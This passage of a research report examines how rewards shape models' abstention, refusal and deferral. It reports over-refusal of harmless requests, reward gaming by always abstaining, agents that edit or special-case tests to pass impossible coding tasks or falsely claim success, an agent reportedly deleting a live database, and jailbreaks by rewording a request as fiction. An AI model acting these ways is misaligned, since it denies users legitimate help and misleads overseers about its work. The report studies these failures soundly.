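3. **Measure the starting model.** Make it answer every training question. If its accuracy is below *t*, abstaining on everything scores higher than answering everything. The trainer can then add questions it is able to answer, or improve its answers before rewarding abstention. A set that is too easy won't teach it to abstain.
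4. **Look for abstentions in its responses.** If there are none, it needs a warm-up with a limited number of them.
5. **Test the grader.** It should accept correct answers in unfamiliar wording and recognise different forms of "I don't know".
6. **Choose how to calculate advantages.** Dividing by the standard deviation can erase the chosen error penalty. Leaving out the division fixes this, but doesn't prevent collapse.

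Trainers usually watch mean reward, but it can rise throughout a collapse. Coverage and the shares of correct and wrong answers, measured on a fixed set of held-out questions, are more informative. If the shares of correct and wrong answers both fall, the trainer should test the model on the same questions without the option to abstain. If the model still gets them right, it has kept the knowledge but now abstains on questions it could answer correctly.

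Plotting the share of groups that contain only errors and abstentions, and the share that contain only abstentions, can also give an earlier warning. The first share shows how much of the training pushes the model towards abstaining regardless of the exact reward, and the second shows how much no longer teaches it anything. Collapse took fewer than ten steps in the Qwen2.5 experiments, so a trainer who checks only every hundred steps could miss it. Returning to an earlier saved version is easiest while that version still answers.

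## How refusal training produces too much deferral

Binary grading encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. Safety training that always rewards refusal has the opposite flaw. It never penalizes the model for refusing a harmless request, so the model has no incentive to risk a penalty by helping.

Suppose a model loses 20 points for complying with a harmful request, 1 point for refusing a harmless one, and none for the right choice. If a request has a probability *h* of being harmful, the model loses 20*h* points on average by complying and 1 − *h* by refusing. Refusing loses fewer points when *h* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 2%, complying loses 0.40 points on average and refusing loses 0.98, so the model should help. At 10%, complying loses 2.00 and refusing loses 0.90, so it should refuse. The model therefore needs to be about 95% sure that a request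 is harmless before complying, the same confidence threshold that an error penalty of 20 sets for factual questions.

If refusing a harmless request carries no penalty, the expected penalty is always zero for refusing and still 20*h* for complying. Refusing is then the better choice at any chance of harm above zero, even one in a million. Lowering the penalty for harm from 20 to 2 would not change this.

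### How refusals become free

A developer can unintentionally create training data that never penalizes refusal. If every safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, a model that refuses everything in the set gets a perfect score. Developers also train on ordinary requests, but few of these look dangerous, so a model can do well on both kinds of example by refusing whatever looks dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) also describes models that associate words such as "kill" with refusal.

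The association can extend beyond single words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the cues in harmful prompts that models had learned to associate with refusal. The closer a harmless question was in meaning to these cues, the more likely the models were to refuse it, even after rewording. Training on harmless examples that resembled the cues reduced this over-refusal substantially more than training on general harmless text, and the models still resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The researchers detected refusals by keyword, so they may have missed partial ones.

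Raters who see only risky prompts can cause the same problem. Suppose 30% of the prompts about killing something in a safety team's queue are harmful, compared with 1% in ordinary use. Suppose also that complying with a harmful prompt carries a penalty of 20 and refusing a harmless one carries a penalty of 1. The raters are right to prefer refusal for the prompts they see, where the average penalty is 6 for complying and 0.7 for refusing. In ordinary use, the average penalty is 0.2 for complying and 0.99 for refusing. A preference reward fitted to these raters' choices would teach the model to refuse in both settings.

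The direct remedy is to penalise refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) does this on harmless prompts by averaging two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from GPT-5-mini, which judges whether the response is a refusal. The developer still has to decide how large this penalty should be compared with the one for helping with something harmful.

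### Training that teaches too much "I don't know"

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" where its own answers were wrong can similarly make it abstain too often. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced an early version of this training, in which the labels are noisy because the model answers each question only once. A question the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of being labelled "I don't know".

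*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that such training made models decline many questions they could answer, and identified two causes:

- **Similar questions with different labels.** A model may know one minor painter's birthplace but not another's. If the two questions look almost the same to the model, the "I don't know" label on one also affects the other.
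- **Labels that go out of date.** Fine-tuning changes what a model knows. It may become able to answer a question during training, while the label still tells it to say "I don't know".

In refusal training, the labels alone are enough to produce too much deferral, whereas abstention collapse in reinforcement learning comes from the reward. A developer can reduce abstention collapse by leaving out questions that the model sometimes answers correctly, and can reduce the deferral caused by refusal training by relabelling the questions during training.

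### Whether one kind of declining spreads to the other

Son and colleagues trained one version of each of three models on knowledge limits and another on safety, then tested each version on both. The knowledge training used the method from the 2024 paper, which aims to avoid the two labelling problems. The safety training taught the models to refuse unsafe requests and to answer harmless ones that look unsafe. The table shows results on TriviaQA and on the harmless prompts from XSTest, a safety test.

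| Model and training | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: declined | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, knowledge | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 43.8% | 11.0% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
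| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, knowledge | 53.3% | 9.2% | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions. In Llama, the share of correct answers fell by 14.6 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by only 0.6, so users lost correct answers and were spared almost no errors. The same training made Llama refuse fewer harmless prompts, so a developer who checked only for over-refusal would have considered it a success.

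The effect of knowledge training spread in the other direction in two of the three models. Llama and Qwen refused far more harmless prompts after this training, although it was about facts. Gemma refused fewer, but its starting point is hard to interpret because the original model refused harmless prompts more often (83%) than unsafe ones (78%).

These results support spreading, but part of the change could be general damage from fine-tuning. Son and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated material, and some versions also lost general ability. Llama's accuracy on grade-school mathematics, for instance, fell from 65.5% to 42.3% after knowledge training.

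The order of training also affected over-refusal. Models trained on knowledge first and safety second refused 15 to 32% of the harmless prompts, while those trained in the reverse order refused 66 to 84%. One likely reason is that the safety data included harmless requests with answers, so training on it last corrected some of the excess caution from knowledge training.

Training against hallucination might also weaken refusals that should remain. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some internal components involved in hallucination also help the model refuse harmful requests. When the researchers suppressed these shared components, attacks on the model succeeded more often. In the experiment by Son and colleagues, knowledge training lowered refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts only slightly, from 100% to 97% in Llama and from 99% to 94.5% in Qwen. A developer who changes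 how a model abstains when unsure or how it refuses harmful requests should test both afterwards.

### Measuring both errors

XSTest (2023) has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, along with matching unsafe prompts. OR-Bench (2024) also uses harmless requests that look dangerous. As with abstention, evaluators need to consider two rates together, here the refusal rate on harmless prompts and the rate of harmful compliance.

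Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 open models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

With weights of 20 and 1, Llama is a better choice than DeepSeek only if more than about 1.8% of requests are harmful. Qwen has lower rates than Llama on both measures, and Airavata has higher rates. The harmful compliance rates are less certain than the over-refusal rates, because the grades from the two language models often differed on harmful compliance but largely matched on over-refusal.

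Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). *Addition by Subtraction* states that over-refusal usually increases as models become safer, which seems to conflict with this result, but both can be true. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so a model that does this better can have lower rates of both errors. But making a given model more cautious without improving its judgment still leads it to refuse more requests of both kinds.

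Anthropic's recent models show this trade-off at much lower rates. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports Anthropic's tests of single requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Each cell gives the rate through the programming interface without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), then the rate on the claude.ai website with a system prompt. The harmful-compliance rates are 100% minus the published rates of harmless responses.

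| Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.35% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% → 1.49% | 0.01% → 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% → 1.21% | 0.35% → 0.55% |

On the website, every model helped with fewer harmful requests and refused more harmless ones. If helping with a harmful request counts 20 times as much as refusing a harmless one, the change is worthwhile for Opus 5 when more than about 0.9% of requests are harmful. The system prompt may not explain the whole change, because Opus 5 always reasons before answering on the website, while the other figures combine runs with and without reasoning.

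These rates don't include requests blocked by the separate classifiers that can run when the models are in use, so users may see more refusals than the rates suggest. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and expects its classifiers to block some harmless work. Refusal rates can also be higher for particular kinds of work. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones.

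Older over-refusal tests no longer separate the leading text models well. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran prompts from ten public test sets on six current models and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated. But over-refusal remains common in models that take spoken requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate in every model tested.

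Graders can also distort measured refusal rates. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used an automatic classifier that counted a response as engagement when a Claude model directed someone with a harmful request to support services. This made the model's refusal rate look low even though it had not helped with the harm. The same classifier could miss over-refusal if a model answered a harmless question with only a helpline number. *Competing Rewards* includes a five-point severity scale that would catch more of these cases. The scale runs from a direct answer, through partial help and a plain refusal, to a response that lectures the user or ends the conversation.

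In December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how well models balance two errors: answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. Any single score for this balance depends on how many refusals of harmless requests its designers consider as bad as one harmful response, so readers also need the rate of each error.

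### Safe completions

Hard refusal training makes a model choose between full help and none based on the user's apparent intent, which is often unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing a celebration, working on a school project or building explosives.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks, one worded neutrally and one that sounded more suspicious. o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the other. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the safe-completion method, withheld the details even when the request was neutral, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for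 the supplier.

The new method, safe completion, judges the response instead of the user's intent. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then scores the response's safety *s* and another its helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

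*r* = *h* × *s*.

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. Suppose a complete answer has a helpfulness of 1, a general answer 0.7 and a curt refusal 0.1. If all three are safe, the complete answer gets the highest reward. If the complete answer is a severe violation, its reward is 0 and the general answer gets the highest reward, 0.7. The curt refusal never gets the highest reward, so refusing a harmless request now lowers the model's reward.

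However, the formula also limits the penalty for harm, because even the gravest violation earns no less than 0. If the only alternative were the curt refusal, a complete answer would earn more on average unless it had over a 90% chance of being a severe violation. With the general answer available, that threshold falls to 30%, still far above the 4.8% in the earlier example. A developer who wants a lower threshold has to rate good refusals more highly or subtract points for violations.

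Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. In the first comparison, safe completion made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly harmless and malicious ones. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

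Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The scale covers only safe responses and gives a hard refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. A better-explained refusal therefore scores higher, so the gain on malicious requests does not mean that the model started fulfilling them. Because training rewarded the same qualities, the human ratings are a useful check.

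For these, three to five people compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: hard refusal → safe completion | 87% → 90% | 30% → 53% |
| o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | 85% → 90% | 32% → 56% |

On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, the safe-completion version of the controlled pair was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful. Unsafe responses were also milder in GPT-5, where 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% in o3. The controlled comparison supports replacing many hard refusals with partial answers. It doesn't show that over-refusal disappears, since a licensed pyrotechnician who asked GPT-5 about ignition would still not get the numbers.

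### Where refusal should stay unconditional

The earlier example also explains why a developer might refuse some requests whatever the apparent intent. If helping once could do a million times as much harm as refusing a harmless request, refusal is the better choice whenever the chance of harm is above about one in a million. A fixed rule avoids relying on an estimate of intent. No model can make that estimate precisely enough from a message, and a developer would need millions of labelled requests to check whether it could.

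A fixed rule also makes rewording less useful to an attacker, who could otherwise keep changing the story behind a request until the model accepts it. If each version has an independent 3% chance of working, at least one of 100 versions will work about 95% of the time. Anthropic found that Opus 5's failures were concentrated in requests that gave the same content a more innocent explanation by presenting it as a mock-up, fiction or role play.

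Developers have therefore kept firm refusals alongside safe completions. OpenAI's safe-completion policy still requires a refusal when a user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A year after introducing safe completions, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a later OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of its next models after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

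Strict rules still hinder legitimate users, so they should cover as little as possible. A ban on all virology questions, which Yuan and colleagues give as an example of excessive caution, would block students and doctors along with attackers. Anthropic's cybersecurity restrictions for Opus 5 are narrower. Its classifiers allow searches for weaknesses in source code, which defenders often need, but block them in compiled programs, where attackers benefit more. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic also uses access controls to exempt some users from its classifiers, so a researcher with a legitimate need doesn't have to prove it to the model in a prompt.

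## Tasks and value judgments without an answer key

The scoring rules described so far require someone to know whether a response was right or whether a request was harmful. That knowledge is often missing when agents carry out tasks. An evaluator may check only the end result, so stopping to ask a question scores no better than failing. On questions of value, people may not agree on what counts as a right answer.

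### When stopping scores the same as failing

SWE-bench gives no credit for stopping to ask about a missing detail. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that such benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as a solution reached by asking.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show what a completion score can miss. They took 48 tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files. An agent that paused to ask for necessary information got no answer and was scored as not completing the task. A separate score recorded whether the agent kept to the constraints.

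Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points, so a developer who looked only at completion would barely notice the violations. But the drop in compliance overstates how careless the agents were, because the check included restrictions that the instructions no longer mentioned.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding only success had an inconsistent effect on how often a model admitted failure. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to report its failures, then trained it 20 separate times on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. The average admission rate was 63%, compared with 68% before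 this training, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate.

A reward that ignores admissions therefore left whether they occurred largely to chance. But an admission in this experiment came after the attempt had already failed, so it didn't reduce the chance of earning a point. The pressure against stopping before a guess should be stronger, because an agent that stops then gives up its chance of a point.

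### Impossible tasks and missing inputs

One way to find out whether an agent will fake success is to give it a task that it can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a function that should return 4 according to the specification passes the test only if it returns 5. The instructions tell agents to put the specification first and to stop if the tests are flawed. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, so the ideal score is 0%.

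On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the output needed to pass it. On a set of simpler problems, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under a loose instruction to 1% under the strictest one.

Agents normally had to keep submitting solutions after each failure. Zhong and colleagues then let them end the run by using a phrase that flagged the task for a human. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. The experiment added this option without retraining the models, so it shows the value of having the option but doesn't measure the effect of rewarding its use.

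According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. One of its tests removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, so any answer to a question would falsely imply that the model had seen the chart. The table shows how often responses were deceptive in three of the tests.

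| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent can't remove | 47% | 17% |

The two models differ in more than this reward, so the table doesn't isolate its effect. The training also used the same kinds of obstacle as the tests, including questions about missing images. On *AbstentionBench*, which covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, the gain was much smaller, from 44% recall to 53%. Rewarding a model for stopping at the kinds of obstacle it sees in training may not teach it to recognise others.

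### Tests that credit stopping or asking

Several benchmarks from 2026 score an agent's decision to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and decline or ask for clarification in the other. The agent earns credit only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts or always stops therefore scores zero, and one that chooses between them at random can't score above 25% on average.

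The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but only 59.1% of those that called for stopping. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Declining after such an action earns no credit, because the score also depends on what the agent has already done.

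*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on industrial quality control, where written standards define when an analysis is valid. For instance, if a gauge fails its accuracy check, the agent should not analyse variation in the gauge's measurements. Stopping for a valid reason counts as completing the task. Across 13 models, agents made the right decision 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent worked out the result of the failed check correctly but ran the analysis anyway.

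The default instructions didn't mention that stopping could count as success. When Peng and colleagues added that information, the highest-ranked agent's accuracy on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on failed checks without a similar loss. Twelve of the 13 agents still made the right decision on fewer than half of the failed checks. As with the open rubrics for factual questions, stating the rule helped, but most models still didn't follow it reliably.

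A test can also let the agent ask and then finish the job. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which an agent must clarify a request, report that it is impossible, or get approval for a costly step, and a simulated user answers its questions. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when the researchers gave it the user's information at the start, so asking accounted for much of the difficulty. Completion is a better measure here than in *AM-Bench* because an agent that asks a good question can then finish the task.

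Trinh and colleagues score the questions that agents ask. They hid three to five necessary facts in each task and gave agents a tool that reveals a fact when the agent asks about it. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 91% of the database tasks when it was given all the facts, but fewer than 40% when it had to ask for them. The Ask-F1 score combines the share of hidden facts that the agent uncovers with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that uncovers 80% of the facts by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores 14.5%.

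They also turned this measure into a training reward. A question that targets a missing fact earns 0.3 points, and an irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1. On these points alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a missing fact. At the end, the agent also earns points equal to the share of missing facts it found. In a task with four missing facts, each discovery adds 0.25, so the threshold falls to about 15%.

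After training with this reward, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and vice versa. However, each test set had only 30 tasks, and part of the gain in completion comes from the task design, since no task can be solved without the hidden facts.

### When to hand a decision to a person

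These tests establish in advance whether the agent should stop. In real use, the right choice also depends on who would take over. Chow's rule rejects a case when confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of who would take over. Research on learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison between the model and the person.

Madras and colleagues (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, compared a model that learned to defer to a decision-maker with one that only learned to reject uncertain cases. When both handed over the same share of cases, the model that learned to defer was more accurate because it adapted to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train such a system from samples of the expert's decisions. One part of the system predicts and the other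 decides when to defer.

The cost of deferring has two parts. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines it as a weight times the expert's error, plus a fixed cost for consulting the expert. Suppose the weight is 1, the model is right with probability *m*, the person is right with probability *h*, and asking costs *k*. Acting then has an expected cost of 1 − *m*, and deferring has an expected cost of 1 − *h* + *k*. Deferring is better when

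*h* − *k* > *m*.

The first two rows of the table use the same model and person, but the downside of asking differs. The last two show why the model's confidence alone isn't enough to decide whether it should ask.

| Model's accuracy | Person's accuracy | Cost of asking | Person's accuracy less cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | Defer |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Act |
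| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.94 | Defer |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Act |

A penalty of 0.10 per interruption means that ten interruptions are as bad as one wrong decision. Over 1,000 decisions like those in the first row, the person would get 850 right, but the interruptions would be as bad as 100 errors, leaving a net score of 750. The model alone would get 700 right. A designer can build this rule into a score by giving each deferral a credit of *h* − *k*, or by scoring the final decision and subtracting the penalty for asking.

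The rule favours asking most strongly when the question is about what the user wants. If a user asks an agent to return "the shirt I bought last week" but bought two, the agent has a 50% chance of picking the right one, while the user knows which one they meant. Asking is better unless it is more than half as bad as returning the wrong shirt.

### Questions of value

Both accuracies in the deferral rule can be measured only if there is a correct decision to compare with. Suppose an agent moderates an online forum and has to decide whether to remove a cruel joke about a politician. Of 100 raters, 55 would remove it and 45 would keep it. They agree on what the joke means and how many people saw it, so more facts would not settle the disagreement, and there is no agreed basis for penalizing either decision as an error.

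A designer could create an answer key from the raters' views, but that would bring back the incentive to guess. If the score compares the agent's choice with that of one rater picked at random, "remove" earns 0.55 points on average, "keep" earns 0.45 and deferring earns 0. If the key is the majority view of all 100 raters, an agent that can predict it earns the full point for "remove". In both cases, the agent scores higher by taking a side on a contested question than by passing it to the forum's owner.

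A penalty for disagreement can make deferring score higher only when answers are scored against one random rater. "Remove" then averages 0.55 − 0.45*L* points, which is less than deferring scores once the penalty *L* exceeds about 1.22. Under the majority key, an agent that predicts the majority is never marked wrong, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter.

Collecting more views makes disagreement harder to see. If the wider population splits 55 to 45 in favor of removal, a panel of five random raters will have a majority for removal only about 59% of the time. Two such panels would often produce opposite keys, which might alert the designer to the disagreement. Panels of thousands would nearly always produce the same key, and answers would be scored as if the question were settled.

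The deferral rule fails here too. A randomly chosen person agrees with the majority 55% of the time, while a model trained to predict the majority might agree with it 95% of the time, so under the rule the model should never ask. But the reason to ask the forum's owner is the owner's authority to decide, not the owner's skill at predicting other people's opinions.

### Substitutes for an answer key

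A designer could reward an agent for reporting the disagreement accurately. If the agent states that a share *q* of people would remove the joke and the true share is 0.55, a reward of 1 − (*q* − 0.55)² is highest when *q* is 0.55. Claiming that everyone would remove it earns about 0.80. This applies the Brier score, which developers have already used to train models to state their confidence in factual answers, to the split among raters. None of the agent benchmarks described here scores reports of a split, so the idea remains a proposal for agents. The true share also depends on whom the designer asks, and someone must still decide whether to remove the joke even when the report is accurate.

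The designer could reward deferral directly by marking a question as contested whenever the smaller side has, say, at least 30% of the raters, and giving the agent the point for deferring on it. The agent would then have a reason to defer on the joke. The cut-off is a value judgment, but the designer can state it openly and change it.

Another option is to have people review decisions afterwards, which Peng and colleagues tried as a form of evaluation. Certified quality-control experts, who did not know which model they were judging, reviewed a sample of reports from 11 agents. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). The automatic scoring was stricter because it counted every forbidden analysis as an error, even if the agent left the result out of its report.

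Those experts had written standards to apply. Reviewers of the forum decision might split 55 to 45 again, so review helps only if the parties have agreed whose judgment counts. Reviewers who know the outcome may also reward luck. If an agent takes a step with a 30% chance of serious harm and nothing goes wrong, an outcome-based score gives it full credit. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time. Peng and colleagues did not test such reviews as a training reward.

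A third approach penalizes only irreversible acts taken without approval. People who disagree about the joke may still agree that the agent shouldn't permanently delete it before the owner has decided. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for an unapproved deletion and 0.1 for hiding the joke while it asks the owner. Even if it also earns an average of 0.55 for siding with the raters, deleting the joke averages −0.45, so it should hide the joke and ask. The designer has to list which acts are irreversible and decide how heavily to penalize them, but doesn't have to rule on the joke. The agent would lose no points for reversible mistakes, however many it made.

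Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They gave coding agents vague instructions for managing software systems, such as a request to delete "the old one" when several items fitted the description. They scored whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, rather than whether it completed the task. Agents did one or both in 56 to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. The test records reversible and irreversible violations alike, so it measures the relevant behaviour but doesn't test a penalty restricted to irreversible acts.

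Current agents seem to take little account of how much damage a mistake could do. When Ji and colleagues reworded an instruction to place the action on a shared or live system, where a mistake would be irreversible, agents were barely less likely to act. Liu and colleagues found that models stopped correctly about as often on tasks that would change something (58.5%) as on tasks that only required providing information (61.8%). As an example of the possible damage, Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups. They link the incident to an instruction that did not enforce the intended limits, and it isn't evidence about how scoring affects agents.

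Written instructions can supply part of the missing answer key. In some *AppWorld-UL* tasks, the user tells the agent to ask before buying if the price has risen. The evaluator can then verify that the agent asked, without deciding whether the higher price was worth paying. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-5's training, the model should stop and admit that it can't finish when it lacks network or hardware access, the task is too large, tools fail, or the user's request lacks a necessary input. A tester can create and check all of these practical obstacles, but the list includes no disagreements about values. OpenAI later added a test for unnecessary confirmation requests to the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its evaluations now cover both failing to stop and stopping unnecessarily.

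## How abstention rewards are gamed and how to check

Models can game a reward for abstaining, that is, score well in a way the designer didn't intend. They don't need to plan this, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward. Gaming is hard to spot in a transcript, since "I don't know" reads the same whether the model lacked the answer, avoided the work of finding it or withheld it.

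### Always abstaining

A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of 0, the lowest possible, and a net score of 0, which is higher than that of any model with more wrong answers than right ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 13 models on a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Net scores calculated from those results are above zero for only four models, so a model that always abstained would rank fifth, ahead of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1.

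Released models rarely go this far. In the original AA-Omniscience results, Jackson and colleagues found that the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%. But a ranking by hallucination rate alone can put a very weak model first, because the rate doesn't measure how many questions a model got right. In an earlier 2026 copy of the benchmark's table, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters.

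Accuracy on attempted questions has the same flaw. A model that answers one question out of 100 and gets it right scores 100%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, notes that this measure encourages models not to attempt questions. It also reports F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which would be only 2% for that model. But F1 still rewards guessing. With *C* correct answers and *A* attempts on *N* questions, it equals 2*C*/(*N* + *A*), so one more attempt raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is above half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an F1 of 55.6% on SimpleQA Verified, so a guess would raise its score on average if the chance of being right were above about 28%.

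Besides the abstention collapse described earlier, researchers have seen a model stop answering altogether when trained on logic puzzles with an error penalty of 20 (*Honesty over Accuracy*). Preference rewards can also favour too much caution. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists overly cautious refusals among its examples of reward hacking.

Low coverage together with low accuracy is the visible sign of gaming. A designer can add a hypothetical model that always abstains to every results table and see where it ranks. It would get a perfect score on *PhantomBench*, which counts every response other than an abstention as a hallucination. A benchmark like this therefore also needs a set of questions about things that exist.

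### Saving effort

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers sometimes subtract points for it. Suppose careful work gives a model an 80% chance of being right but incurs a 0.7-point length penalty. If a wrong answer loses *L* = 1 point, trying earns 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1 points on average, while abstaining immediately earns 0. The model therefore scores better by abstaining on a question it could probably have answered.

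An effort cost of *k* raises the confidence threshold from *L*/(1 + *L*) to (*L* + *k*)/(1 + *L*). Here, the threshold rises from 50% to 85%. Capping the length penalty at 0.1 would keep it at or below 55%.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* shows that even a small length penalty can strongly affect training. For models with about 4 billion parameters, the penalty was 0.0001 points for every token after the first 200. Across the four models tested, average reasoning length on answerable questions fell from 1,055 tokens to 275, and accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. Training without the length penalty reduced accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

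At that rate, the penalty for 1,055 tokens was less than 0.09 points. The penalty may have had such a large effect because training normalized the rewards, which magnifies small differences in length when all the responses in a group are equally correct. The experiment shows that a length penalty can lead to fewer correct answers, but it is still only a prediction that models will abstain to save effort.

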